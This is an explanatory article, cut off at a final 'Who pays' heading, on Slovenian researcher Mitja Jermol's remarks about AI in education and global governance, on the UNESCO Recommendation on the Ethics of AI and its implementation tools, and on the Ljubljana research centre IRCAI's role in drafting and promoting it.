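# Mitja Jermol on global AI governance and UNESCO's ethics of AI work

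## Mitja Jermol's posts and the UNESCO Recommendation on AI ethics

Mitja Jermol is a Slovenian researcher in artificial intelligence and online education at the Jožef Stefan Institute, a public research institute in Ljubljana. He holds two posts connected with UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. His UNESCO Chair covers open technologies for open educational resources and open learning, and he is Deputy Director of the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI), based at the same institute. Open educational resources (OER) are teaching materials that anyone may use, adapt and share for free. These posts are his main connection with global AI governance, the effort to agree across borders on how governments and companies should build and use AI. His few public remarks on that subject are mostly about education.

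That emphasis fits his career. According to the biography on IRCAI's *AI and Circular Economy* page, in 1996 he took a master's degree at the University of Ljubljana's Faculty of Mechanical Engineering and became head of research and development at DZS, an educational publisher. Before he moved to the institute, he also led a publishing-house group on distance education and e-learning. At the institute he heads the Centre for Knowledge Transfer and runs VideoLectures.Net, a website of recorded academic lectures. In 2014 he chaired the global conference of the OpenCourseWare Consortium, whose members publish their course materials openly. According to Frankfurter Buchmesse's 2026 speaker profile, *Mitja Jermol*, he has taken part in more than 30 European research projects, on subjects including cognitive systems and intelligent transport, and co-founded several of the institute's spin-off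 companies. Neither biography mentions work in law, diplomacy or regulation.

Neither post makes him a UNESCO official, although the book fair gives his affiliation as "IRCAI/UNESCO". A UNESCO Chair is a university or institute post that UNESCO recognises for research and teaching in one of its fields. The host institution normally pays for it, and the holder speaks as an academic. IRCAI is a category 2 centre, meaning a member state (here Slovenia) set it up and funds it, and it works under UNESCO's auspices without being part of UNESCO. Its staff can speak for the centre, so Jermol's remarks are his own or at most IRCAI's. UNESCO's positions come from its member states and its Director-General.

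### What states adopted in 2021, and how many of them

UNESCO sets out its position on AI mainly in its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The General Conference, the assembly of all member states, ordered a draft in November 2019. Experts nominated by governments negotiated the text in two sessions, in April and June 2021. UNESCO (2021) put attendance at around 300 people from 102 member states, a little over half the membership. The General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021.

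Accounts differ on how many states that was. UNESCO has 193 member states adopting the text by acclamation, that is, without a counted vote. An agenda from the agency's Cairo office, UNESCO (2025), has "all 194". The right figure is 193. The extra state is the United States, which left under the first Trump administration and came back only in 2023, as UN News recounts in *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025). It was not a member in 2021 and adopted nothing; 194 is the later membership read back into the earlier event. (Nor are these the same 193 states that make up the United Nations. UNESCO's membership in 2021 included Palestine and lacked both the United States and Israel.)

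### What a recommendation obliges a state to do

Under Article IV of UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), the General Conference can adopt conventions by a two-thirds majority or recommendations by a simple majority. A convention binds the states that ratify it. States don't have to follow a recommendation, but they must submit it to their "competent authorities" within a year of the session's close and report on what they have done about it to the General Conference, which considers the reports. Article IV sets no penalty for neglecting either duty, although a state that falls far enough behind on its dues loses its vote.

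UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) says that states should apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis", through whatever laws or other measures their own constitutional practice requires. It is looser on reporting than a UNESCO recommendation on education, which has a clause recommending that states report on their follow-up at dates the General Conference sets. The AI text has no such clause among its adopting provisions, so reporting rests on UNESCO's Constitution and on a chapter about monitoring. The guide *UNESCO instruments*, from the campaign group the Right to Education Initiative, takes a stricter view of UNESCO recommendations in general, holding that states are "politically and morally obliged" to carry them out. That may be so, but no one enforces this moral duty, so it depends on governments caring about their reputation.

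### Values, principles and policy areas

The Recommendation has 141 numbered paragraphs in three main layers. The values are the most general, the principles turn them into norms for AI, and the policy areas list what governments should do.

| Layer | Number | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 4 | Human rights and dignity; flourishing of the environment and ecosystems; diversity and inclusiveness; peaceful, just and interconnected societies |
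| Principles | 10 | Proportionality and doing no harm; safety and security; fairness and non-discrimination; sustainability; privacy and data protection; human oversight; transparency and explainability; responsibility and accountability; awareness and literacy; multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance |
| Policy areas | 11 | Ethical impact assessment; governance and stewardship; data; development and international cooperation; environment; gender; culture; education and research; communication and information; economy and labour; health and social well-being |

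Most of this is general, but some provisions are specific. AI systems should not have legal personality, and people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to them. Anyone whose rights are affected by an AI-based decision should be able to learn the reasons for it and put their case to a staff member with the power to correct it. The text also says that AI systems "should not be used" for social scoring or mass surveillance. BioEdge reported that it "explicitly bans" both, but the text is voluntary and cannot ban anything.

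The Recommendation does not give a fixed definition of AI, on the grounds that any definition would soon need changing. It covers systems that process data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", which is broad enough to include the chatbots and software agents that arrived after 2021. It acknowledges in paragraph 11 that its values and principles can conflict, and leaves each conflict to a "contextual assessment" within the limits of human rights law. This is sensible as ethics, but it also gives governments plenty of room to claim that what they already planned to do complies.

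Three groups of provisions bear most closely on Jermol's work and IRCAI's. Under one of them, on international cooperation, states should work through international organisations to support AI for development by pooling expertise, funding, data and infrastructure. Paragraph 81 is about as close as the Recommendation comes to describing the role of a centre like IRCAI. It adds that states should promote "research and innovation centres and networks" in which researchers from poorer countries participate more and hold more of the leadership roles.

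The preamble acknowledges that low- and middle-income countries "have been underrepresented in the AI ethics debate". Paragraph 28 gives the most technologically advanced countries "a responsibility of solidarity with the least advanced". Under paragraph 60, states should set up mechanisms to bring every member state into international discussions of AI governance, for instance by providing funds or ensuring equal regional participation. They should also make it easier for people to travel to the meetings. Under another provision, developers from countries with ethical standards for AI should keep to those standards when they export to countries that have none. No paragraph specifies a sum of money or a deadline.

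The education chapter begins with AI literacy for the public "on all levels in all countries", then covers basic skills, from reading and arithmetic to coding, especially in places where these are weak. In classrooms, "AI should support the learning process without reducing cognitive abilities", and any system that monitors pupils, assesses their abilities or predicts their behaviour should meet strict requirements. Courses on AI ethics should be available in local and indigenous languages and in formats that people with disabilities can use. A separate paragraph on public awareness calls for "open and accessible education", the phrase closest to the subject of Jermol's Chair.

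### From text to practice

According to a UNESCO brochure, the Recommendation gave UNESCO the job of building two tools, which it launched in Prague on 13 December 2022 at its first Global Forum on the Ethics of AI. The Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) examines a whole country, while the Ethical Impact Assessment examines a particular AI system.

UNESCO's staff made the RAM by breaking the Recommendation's themes down into more concrete indicators, with guidance from a group of outside experts. UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology* also sets out which bodies in a country need to take part and how UNESCO and the government divide the work. The country then answers questionnaires, supplemented by other participatory methods, on five dimensions. ILIA, the Latin American AI index, lists the dimensions as legal and regulatory, social and cultural, economic, scientific and educational,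 and technological and infrastructural. According to ITEdgeNews, in *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy*, the assessment tests whether existing laws and policies are adequate and how much technical capacity public servants have.

UNESCO assessed El Salvador's preparedness against the Recommendation with the National Artificial Intelligence Agency, the government's own AI body, and other public institutions, international organisations, academics and companies. UNESCO and the agency had a finished report in 2026, which Digital Watch, an internet-policy observatory, summarised in *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*. According to the summary, the country has strong legal structures, including laws on data protection and cybersecurity, and a leading place in the region on readiness indicators. The praise should be discounted a little,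 because the agency helped to produce the assessment and is also responsible for much of what it covers. However, working with the agency gives UNESCO access to facts that an outside assessor would struggle to get. The government is responsible for acting on the findings.

Other countries have used different partners. In Ukraine, UNESCO and the consultancy PMCG opened the assessment with a joint public event in Kyiv, according to PMCG's *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine*. UNESCO and India's IT ministry launched India's report in February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* names a private donor, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, as a supporter.

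Tim Curtis, UNESCO's regional director for South Asia, gave the latest count of participating countries as "over 80" at a panel on 20 February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *AI That Empowers Safety Growth and Social Inclusion in Action* (2026). The figure was more than 50 when UNESCO published the method, and UNESCO reported that in 2024 it helped 60 member states work the Recommendation's principles into laws and policies. The 80 probably includes countries at every stage, from an opening event to a published report, rather than only those with finished assessments. The number has since grown, as Kazakhstan began its assessment in May 2026, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO's AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026).

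The Ethical Impact Assessment evaluates individual AI systems. Governments should adopt a procedure for it, especially for public authorities, that lets assessors examine algorithms, data and design, and that includes external review. The assessors identify benefits and risks, with particular attention to vulnerable groups, labour rights and the environment, and propose ways to prevent or monitor harm. Developers should broadly test any system that might endanger human rights before putting it on the market. Public authorities should also first consider whether AI is appropriate for the task, and should prohibit uses that would violate the state's human rights obligations. The findings should be open to the public "where appropriate", which each government can interpret for itself.

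Reporting is the last and least developed step. States should monitor their own policies "credibly and transparently", according to their own conditions and constitutional arrangements. To do this, they "may wish to consider" an ethics commission, an observatory or a mechanism for sharing experience, but there is no inspectorate to check on them.

### The objection that nothing compels compliance

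When UNESCO presented the Recommendation in November 2021, journalists asked what would become of recommendations that nobody has to follow. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) reports that UNESCO officials replied that member states knew the world "needs" the agreement and that it was a step in the right direction. This doesn't really answer the question. Audrey Azoulay, then Director-General, was more exact, saying that the text set a global framework and gave states "the responsibility to apply it at their level".

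UNESCO has a better argument than either of these. In a flyer on the Recommendation, it explained that the two tools were a response to the fact that governments cannot regulate every aspect of AI without stifling innovation. On this view, a government that knows where its own gaps are will do more good than one that must obey a rigid treaty. UNESCO's Constitution also forbids it to intervene in essentially domestic matters, and a convention would have needed two-thirds of the votes and then ratification country by country. The states most worth binding could have declined to ratify. The voluntary text put all of UNESCO's 2021 member states on record behind the same principles.

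It is much harder to establish whether that has changed what governments do. Khaled El Enany, Azoulay's successor, said in September 2026 that countries are increasingly turning the principles into "concrete policies, strategies and institutions", in the words of Qatar News Agency's *Ahead of Forum Kickoff, UNESCO Chief Says AI Governance Requires Combined Global* (2026). But UNESCO's figures, 60 countries assisted in 2024 and over 80 taking part in the RAM, measure its own activity and don't show how many laws would have been different without the Recommendation. UNESCO and its partners themselves seem to regard the question as open. Their joint June call for papers, in IRCAI's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (GFEAI) 2026* (2026), invited researchers to examine critically how the text has worked in practice.

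Evidence about companies is less encouraging. At the February 2026 panel, Namit Agarwal of the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that rates large firms, reported that close to 40% of the technology companies it had assessed publish AI principles. Just over 10% met its expectations on governance, and none of 200 had disclosed a human rights impact assessment. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* describes similar findings from a 2026 UNESCO report, in which 31% of companies claimed to have AI training programmes, while 12% offered structured training with comprehensive coverage. The Recommendation leaves it to states to make companies adhere to its principles, so these figures reflect badly on governments as well as firms. They show how easy it is to publish principles, but not whether a binding treaty would have done better, since there is no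 comparable group of companies under one.

### The American withdrawal

States can leave UNESCO, just as they can disregard its recommendations. The United States announced in July 2025 that it would leave. The White House objected to "divisive social and cultural causes", to the agency's focus on the UN's development goals and to its admission of Palestine. Under Article II of UNESCO's Constitution, a notice of withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the following year, so in early December 2026 the United States is still a full member. There is no sign of a reversal. 凤凰网's *“美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026), a Chinese news report of 30 September 2026 about a different American exit, still listed UNESCO among the bodies that Washington has said it will leave.

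The United States supplies about 8% of UNESCO's budget, and Al-Monitor's *UN cultural agency selects Egypt's El-Enany new chief* (2025) reports that this funding will stop when the US withdrawal takes effect. Azoulay said in 2025 that the agency had anticipated the decision and found other donors, and that private contributions had doubled since 2018. Membership will also shrink, perhaps by two. Nicaragua decided to leave in 2025 as well, according to Arab News' *Egyptian takes reins at UN cultural agency rocked by Trump pullout*, and if it gave formal notice that year, the same rule means it will leave on the same day as the United States. Membership would then fall from 194 to 192, compared with 193 in 2021.

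The legal effect on the Recommendation itself is almost nil, because the United States took no part in adopting it and has no binding commitment under it to give up. American companies have taken up parts of it without their government's involvement. At the February 2026 panel, Google's global head of human rights, Alex Walden, listed UNESCO's recommendations among the standards that inform the company's work, and Hector Duroir of Microsoft said that his company's programme for reviewing sensitive uses of AI draws on them.

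## What Jermol has said about governing AI

Jermol's traceable public remarks are one newspaper interview, some talks and a line in a press release. None of them mentions the Recommendation. He was nearly always speaking to teachers, students or others who work in education, so readers have to infer his views on governing AI from what he told these people about schools.

### The Italia Oggi interview, February 2025

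Jermol's fullest statement is an interview with Alessandra Ricciardi, which the Italian newspaper *Italia Oggi* published on 3 February 2025. IRCAI published the full English text four days later. Jermol had spoken in Milan at the Next Gen AI Summit, which the Italian education ministry held from 31 January to 3 February for more than 1,500 people, mostly students and teachers. Ricciardi asked him five questions, all about schools or the summit.

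Jermol began by saying that AI gives schools a chance to rethink how they teach, but is developing so fast that it requires constant "experimentation, testing and validation in real teaching and learning contexts". He added that schools should share what works. This is sensible advice in a field without settled methods, but it leaves open who should approve a trial and what a school owes its pupils if one goes badly.

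He sounds bolder on one of the ministry's quote cards, Scuola Futura's *Highlights from the Milan Edition* (2025): "The future belongs to those who embrace experimentation", with failure in start-ups and innovation "just part of the learning process". A failed start-up mostly costs its founders and investors money, whereas a failed classroom trial costs children part of their schooling, so the comparison only goes so far. (The wording may not be exactly his. The summit's programme, Scuola Futura's *Next Gen AI Summit* (2025), describes a control room where staff would use AI software to condense what speakers said into short messages.)

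Ricciardi then asked how young people approach AI and what role international guidelines could play. Jermol talked about the students and did not mention the Recommendation. He said the students could see that nobody had an established way of using AI well in education, and that adults should give them the means to shape "relevant policies" as well as teaching programmes and methods. He thought the summit could contribute to policy guidelines and that other countries should try the format.

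The format was a fairly modest way to make policy. According to Scuola Futura, the organisers planned to divide students from different schools and regions into 40 groups, each with a mentor, to write a position paper. Each paper was to have a title, a subtitle and a short caption, and would go back to schools and "the world of innovation". The programme for the closing days listed the education minister, Giuseppe Valditara, and UNESCO's head of education, Stefania Giannini, so the ideas had some chance of reaching people with power. The students were still due to work on their papers on the morning of 3 February, the day the interview came out, so Jermol was probably praising their engagement rather than anything they had written.

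He then claimed that UNESCO Chairs are "in an ideal position" to arrange this kind of cooperation between countries. His own Chair offers some support for that. It coordinates Open Education for a Better World (OE4BW) with the University of Nova Gorica, a programme in which volunteer experts mentor people developing OER. By October 2024 the programme had supported 450 projects and involved 537 people from 45 countries over seven years, according to IRCAI's *OE4BW Strategic Meeting 2024* (2024). These are the organisers' own figures, and they don't show how many of the materials were used in classrooms, but they are good evidence that a Chair can bring people from different countries together to make teaching materials. Student participation in policy is harder to arrange, because a Chair has no authority over a ministry.

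When Ricciardi asked how to keep young people from becoming AI's victims, Jermol recommended critical thinking and the scientific method, which he said matter more "in a world where everything can be manipulated". He did not mention duties for the companies that make the tools. The omission may reflect the question, which was about what schools should teach, more than his priorities.

Jermol's last answer comes closest to global governance. Asked whether AI in schools could reduce inequality by including less advanced countries, he said "Absolutely" and quoted a UNESCO text on education as a human right that lifts people out of poverty. He saw "enormous potential" in combining AI with open education. However, he said that "the development of AI is currently concentrated in the richest countries", which could widen the gap between them and the rest. He said that international bodies, including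 the UN, UNESCO, the EU, the African Union and the OECD, had recognised the problem and were discussing solutions, but he now wanted "concrete and timely action".

He named no particular action or deadline. His list also includes bodies with very different powers, since the EU can pass binding law while the OECD mostly advises. He did not indicate in the answer which of them he wants to take the lead.

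### A remark on regulation from IRCAI's early years

Jermol's most direct sentence about regulation is in a press release announcing that Mark Minevich, a technology strategist, would chair IRCAI's committee on AI policy. He said that international policies and regulations "properly addressing various aspects of AI" would be "among the main research and support activities" of the centre. CEO Insights published the release as *UNESCO Appoints Artificial Intelligence Expert, Global Digital and Cognitive Strategist Mark Minevich*. It is undated, but Jermol's use of the future tense suggests that it comes from the first years of IRCAI, which celebrated its sixth anniversary in 2026.

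The release's headline could mislead readers because it attributes the appointment to UNESCO, when Minevich was joining IRCAI. The passage about "human centric and responsible use" of technology could also be mistaken for Jermol's, but it comes from Marko Grobelnik, his colleague in IRCAI's management. In his own sentence, Jermol treats regulation as an appropriate subject for the centre to study and support. His word "properly" implies that some rules would work badly, though he gave no examples. The sentence was written to welcome a colleague, so it is limited evidence of his views.

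### Slides and a lecture on adaptive learning

In his other early material, Jermol discusses policy mostly as a matter of how education is run. His 2021 slides in Slovenian, *Umetna inteligenca in prihodnost vseživljenjskega učenja* ("Artificial intelligence and the future of lifelong learning"), are on a website of Slovenia's institute for adult education. In them, he contrasts a "mechanistic" system, which delivers the same content to everyone in the manner of Frederick Taylor's factories, with one that adapts to each learner. He divides education into six layers: infrastructure, content, methods and services, programmes, models of added value, and policies, which cover rules, organisation, quality assurance and funding.

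Jermol presents AI as a way to handle the scale of education, which he puts at 1.2 million schools, more than 80 million teachers and over two billion open resources. Software would model each learner, calculate what that person can already do, generate a path through the available materials and award small certificates along the way. One slide shows the kind of data used to model individuals, such as site visits, persistent cookies, device type, and time spent, measured in one-minute steps.

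This part of his technical work raises an issue under the Recommendation, which calls for strict requirements for systems that monitor pupils or assess their abilities. The slides contain nothing about consent or data protection, but Jermol may well have discussed both aloud.

He described a similar programme in *Opening Education with Artificial Intelligence*, an undated lecture for eMadrid, a network of Madrid universities working on educational technology. According to the abstract, AI was already doing well in fields including cybersecurity and the military, but few applications had spread widely in education. Jermol wanted education to be "open, global, personalized" and accessible to everyone. He promised to demonstrate tools from the Jožef Stefan Institute, including "a global learning general AI". By this he probably meant a teaching assistant for all subjects, like the one he labelled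 "open source and open knowledge AI" on his 2021 slides, rather than artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most intellectual work.

### Trieste and Maribor, 2025

On 26 February 2025, three weeks after the Milan interview, Jermol and Matjaž Kljun of the University of Primorska spoke to teachers at the France Prešeren science lyceum in Trieste. Kljun's research group, HICUP Lab, summarised the event in *Mitja Jermol (IJS) and Matjaž Kljun (UP) in Trieste about AI*. The two men discussed AI as a tool based on advanced statistics, and the case for teaching computational thinking so that children understand what the technology can and can't do. The summary also describes AI as becoming more widespread and Europe as able to "play an important role". It doesn't separate the two speakers' remarks, so the one about Europe, the only one that bears on governance, could be either man's.

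The Maribor conference of 6 to 10 October 2025 is better documented. More than 100 teachers, experts and officials from over 30 Asian and European countries met there to discuss AI in teaching. The Asia-Europe Foundation (ASEF, 2025) paraphrases Jermol's opening remarks. He said education was moving from rule-based systems to adaptive ones, and from delivering content to building capability. He wanted users of AI to keep "3 Cs" in mind (credibility, capacity and captured value) and to hold to "H.E.A.R.T.", which stands for human agency, equity, accountability, reliability and transparency.

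H.E.A.R.T. is the closest thing to a list of governance principles attributed to Jermol. It overlaps heavily with the Recommendation's ten principles but omits privacy and sustainability. A five-letter acronym for a welcome speech has to leave things out, and nothing in ASEF's account suggests he meant it to replace the longer list. The account doesn't explain how he would apply any of the five principles, for example by saying who should be accountable when an AI system marks a pupil's work wrongly.

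His best-known line, "AI will not transform education, people will," comes from the same conference and appears at the top of IRCAI's *Teachers Explore Ethical AI Through Innovative Teaching Projects at ASEFClassNet18 Conference* (2025). It seems somewhat at odds with his statement to *Italia Oggi* eight months earlier that AI can change learning systems. The two are compatible if he meant that AI makes the change possible and people decide what it will be, but that is an interpretation.

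Jermol also sat on the five-member jury for the conference's teaching awards. In one winning project, pupils aged 13 to 17 wrote codes of conduct for AI, a small example of the student participation he had called for in Milan. The jury as a whole chose the winners, so the award isn't evidence of his own opinion of such codes.

### Events with no remarks to go on

Jermol has appeared at other events too. Scuola Futura listed him as a speaker at the Italian ministry's follow-up summit in Naples in October 2025, though a listing shows only that the organisers expected him. His Chair also helped to run the OE4BW strategic meeting in Ljubljana in October 2024, where the main topic was AI in open education. But the six recordings in *OE4BW Strategic Meeting and LOE on-campus 2024* (2024) are all of other speakers, including Wayne Holmes on how open education can use AI and Joost Groot Kormelink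 on whether open education is "a broken promise".

The Frankfurt Book Fair (Frankfurter Buchmesse) lists Jermol as a participant in an online session on 17 September 2026. Its *Truth or Fake* (2026) gives the session's subjects as misinformation, creativity, cultural diversity and trust. IRCAI followed with a panel at the fair on 7 October. The centre's advance notice, IRCAI (2026), called for technology that is "responsible, inclusive and human-centred", but this is the centre's wording and shouldn't be attributed to Jermol. The same applies to the centre's stated belief that AI can "positively influence human behaviour", which appears above his name on IRCAI's circular economy page because he chairs that committee.

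He doesn't usually speak publicly for IRCAI on policy either. Of about a hundred headlines in IRCAI's *News*, only the one for the Milan interview names him. The centre took part in a UNESCO consultation on the Global Dialogue, the UN's new forum on AI governance, in April 2026, but we can't infer his views from that. His lectures may include more on the subject. Slovenia's research register records 23 audiovisual items under his name in COBISS's *MSc Mitja Jermol*.

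### How the remarks fit together

Jermol has never set out a theory of AI governance. His remarks do fit together into an argument, if one allows for some filling in:

1. Education is a human right and reduces poverty and inequality. He states this, quoting UNESCO.

2. AI and open educational resources could bring that right to many more people. He states this too.

3. Nobody yet has an established way of using AI in schools, so schools should test it and share the results. Both halves are his. The "so" is inferred, since the reason he gave for testing was the speed of AI's development.

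4. The people who will live with the results should help to decide how schools use AI. He states this for students. For teachers it is an inference from the Maribor line.

5. Rich countries dominate the development of AI, which could widen the gap between them and poorer ones. He states this.

6. International organisations should act, and UNESCO Chairs can connect the countries involved. He states both, but in separate answers. He offered the Chairs as a way of spreading student participation, not as a cure for the concentration of AI development.

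7. Testing, participation and open sharing should also guide the governance of AI outside education. This is entirely inferred.

The argument is weakest between steps 5 and 6. Jermol says that the *development* of AI is concentrated, but open teaching materials and networks of academics mainly help people to use it. A country could teach its pupils about AI very well and still depend on models that foreign companies build and price. In his defence, a country needs trained people before it can develop anything, and other countries could adapt an assistant based on open-source software. However, he hasn't made that case in any traceable remark.

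Step 7 is also weak. A school can stop a trial that isn't working, and the damage is usually local. That is less true of an AI system that millions of people already rely on, so we can't infer from a preference for learning by experiment in classrooms how much experiment Jermol would accept elsewhere.

Jermol's traceable remarks include no view on whether international rules for AI should be binding. The Minevich remark shows that he thought regulation was worth working on, but that could mean a treaty, national laws or voluntary standards. His remarks also don't cover frontier models, the most capable systems from the leading developers, or whether anyone should limit their training or release.

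Jermol doesn't mention catastrophic risk either. The closest he comes is mentioning manipulation and the danger of becoming "victims of AI", a phrase in the quotation that IRCAI placed above the interview. IRCAI has responded to the AI safety debate as an institution, but its response isn't a personal statement by Jermol, its deputy director. He may think these dangers are remote or leave them to colleagues, but it is equally possible that nobody asked him about them at a teachers' conference.

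## How international centres help carry out the Recommendation

IRCAI can take some of the action that Jermol wants from international bodies. The argument for such centres is that the Recommendation leaves most of the work to governments, many of which have few people who understand AI, and that a centre staffed by researchers can lend them expertise. UNESCO also gets help that Slovenia pays for.

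Judging whether this works means separating what a centre does, such as holding a workshop or drawing up a list, from the laws, policies or AI systems that change as a result. IRCAI's activities are easy to document because the centre publicises them. Their effects would be harder to trace because they would mostly show up in other people's decisions.

### Approval in 2019, launch in 2021

UNESCO's General Conference approved IRCAI in November 2019. The Slovenian press agency STA dates the centre's establishment to March 2020. The launch event took place on 29 and 30 March 2021, and IRCAI counted 1,083 registered participants from 123 countries. Azoulay, then Director-General, told them that UNESCO had many centres but none yet dealt with AI.

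IRCAI also used the event to look for partners for ten projects it planned for that year. The projects included a journal, a network of research centres, an AI olympiad and an "AI Policy Transfer Help Desk". By then IRCAI had done its main work on the Recommendation.

### IRCAI's part in the drafting

A group of experts, rather than IRCAI, wrote the first version of the draft Recommendation. The Director-General appointed them in March 2020, and they worked online for about six weeks. UNESCO acknowledged in *Toward a draft text of a recommendation on the ethics* that Japan helped pay for the drafting. When UNESCO released *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), it warned that the text was not exhaustive and did not necessarily represent the views of member states. It then held a public consultation from June to August, which included virtual meetings in every region and,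 according to UNESCO, drew more than 800 online responses.

IRCAI and Slovenia's education ministry hosted one of these meetings in the last week of July. According to STA, UNESCO had invited 23 countries besides Slovenia to nominate experts, including Albania, Estonia and Azerbaijan, though some may not have attended. According to the programme, IRCAI's *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, the participants split into three working groups. Moderators and rapporteurs prepared the results in closed sessions, and each group reported to everyone on 29 July. IRCAI then wrote the meeting report.

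Hosting a regional consultation didn't require a specialist centre. Egypt's communications ministry hosted the Arab meeting two weeks later, with more than 30 experts, according to India Education Diary's *The draft text of the UNESCO Recommendation*. IRCAI's more distinctive contribution was to analyse the feedback from six regional consultations together. Whoever summarises that much feedback has some influence over which points the drafters notice.

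IRCAI has described this analysis in two ways. In *Analysis of 6 Regional Consultations on the UNESCO Recommendation* (2021), the abstract of a talk at the launch, it claimed to have analysed "the feedback of all UNESCO Member States". On its page *AI and Ethics*, it claims only to have helped "synthesise the feedback" from the other regional meetings. The second description is more believable because the meetings collected experts' views rather than official national positions, and only 48 member states and two observers sent written comments when UNESCO later asked governments for them.

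Those comments came later, which matters for tracing IRCAI's influence. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) gives the order of events. The experts revised their text after the summer consultation, and UNESCO sent the result to member states in September 2020. UNESCO staff worked the states' comments into the draft in January and February 2021, and governments negotiated the final wording that spring.

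The opening sentence changed during drafting. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) referred to AI's "profound and dynamic impact" on societies, ecosystems and human lives. By 25 June 2021, UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) had changed this to "profound and dynamic positive and negative impacts" and added the environment to the list of things affected. It also attributed influence over human thinking to the "use" of AI rather than to AI itself. UNESCO (2021) kept all three changes in the adopted text.

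IRCAI was probably not the source of them. Its consultation ended before the first draft went out, so anything the experts took from it should already have been in that draft. The states' comments or the negotiations are more likely sources. If IRCAI had any influence, it would appear in the changes between the version of May 2020 and the draft of September 2020. To show that, someone would have to match a changed phrase to IRCAI's report and rule out the 800 online responses, which the experts were considering at the same time. There is no known link between any phrase in the adopted text and IRCAI's work.

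Azoulay described the centre's role in the drafting as important. But she was speaking at its launch, where generous words are expected, and she thanked the team for leading the regional consultation. That work was useful, but we can't tell from this whether the text would have been different without it.

### What IRCAI has done since adoption

UNESCO later asked IRCAI to support a group of experts on implementing the Recommendation. The request suggests that UNESCO was satisfied with the earlier work, but IRCAI describes only the request, so it is unclear what support it gave. In a smaller, better documented project, IRCAI helped the German, Dutch and Slovenian national commissions for UNESCO publish a brochure on the Recommendation in English and German, and released the design file to the public.

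The centre's most regular contribution is to the Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, UNESCO's conference on the Recommendation. For the third forum, held in Bangkok from 24 to 27 June 2025, IRCAI and UNESCO issued a worldwide call for papers and chose 36 for a research workshop. The forum had more than 2,700 participants from 90 countries, according to IRCAI's *UNESCO publishes official proceedings from the Global Forum* (2026). The proceedings came out in January 2026 and contain 36 abstracts, not full papers.

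Twelve of the 36 received prizes or honourable mentions, and IRCAI's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (GFEAI) 2025* describes them. Nancy Kwangwa, a university librarian, reported on an AI literacy course for students and staff at the Women's University in Africa. Yomna Omran, an official in Egypt's communications ministry, presented her government's mix of binding law and voluntary charter as a model for other countries. A team in Thailand tested an app that reminds elderly people to take their medicine, and missed doses fell by 9.3% in the pilot.

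Some of this work has had effects, but the authors did it before they came to Bangkok. The workshop could still have mattered if an official went home and copied another country's policy, but attendance figures can't show whether that happened. A paper on Brazil's AI observatory, which shared third prize, has an IRCAI researcher, João Pita Costa, among its seven authors. IRCAI helped run the competition, so the prize is weak evidence of the paper's quality.

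IRCAI planned another workshop for the fourth forum, in Riyadh, with UNESCO and the city's International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE). Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) reports that the forum opened on 15 September with a ceremony at which UNESCO's deputy head, Åsa Regnér, said that "governance struggles to keep pace" with AI.

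The workshop's outcome is less certain. IRCAI had scheduled it for 14 September, the day before the ceremony, and promised proceedings by 31 October. The headlines on IRCAI's news page run to at least 28 October and include the call for papers, but none is about the workshop itself or its proceedings. The organisers may still have held it, as the Bangkok proceedings took seven months to appear.

IRCAI's Top 100 is a list of AI projects that serve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. IRCAI announced it at the 2021 launch and most recently compiled it for 2025. Past entries include Mbaza AI, open-source software for monitoring wildlife in places without reliable internet, and a system in the Mexican state of Jalisco that refers diabetic patients with signs of eye disease to specialists. Another is MALENA, which the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, uses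 to search documents for more than 1,200 terms that signal environmental, social or governance risks.

These are working systems, and some clearly do good, but other organisations built them and IRCAI selected them for the list. A place on the list may help a small team find partners or money, which was one of the list's aims, but the International Finance Corporation would presumably have built MALENA anyway.

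Several of the ten projects that IRCAI announced for 2021 went ahead, though not all on time. IRCAI gave its first AI award that year and later launched its research network, NAIXUS. The journal published its first issue in 2024, and 90 young people took part in the first olympiad that September. The policy help desk, which would have been the most direct way to help governments apply the Recommendation, doesn't appear in any headline on the news page. It may have operated without publicity or under another name. Still, the projects that visibly succeeded are those that a research community can run without waiting for a government to act.

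### The "ethical by design" agenda

In autumn 2026 IRCAI published an international research agenda for AI that is "ethical by design", which it presented as a response to the global debate on AI safety and to calls from leading technology executives. IRCAI had already said on its ethics page that it must practise "ethical by design" in its own work, meaning that ethical principles should shape its applications rather than serve as a final check. It planned an ethics working group, whose tasks included advising on what the phrase means.

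IRCAI can apply this to the systems it builds. It has no comparable control over the companies that develop the most capable models, which are the focus of much of the safety debate. The agenda could influence those companies indirectly if funders pay for the research and it produces methods that developers want to use. That would take time, so for now the agenda counts as activity rather than a result.

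### Looking for effects

The work that came closest to government policy may be a profile of Georgia's digital economy, published by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for telecommunications, with the help of IRCAI experts. The profile examines the country's opportunities and difficulties in AI. A government could use such a document to write a strategy, but showing that the profile affected policy would require evidence that Georgia did so and that the advice influenced the strategy.

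None of IRCAI's headlines mentions a law or national policy that changed because of the centre. This is limited evidence that the centre had no influence, because ministries seldom credit a research centre for a clause in a bill, advice is often confidential, and headlines are a poor place to look for either. The evidence suggests that the centre is busy but leaves its effect on governments unknown. IRCAI could cheaply reduce this uncertainty by asking officials, a year after they attended its events, what they had done differently.

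### Who pays

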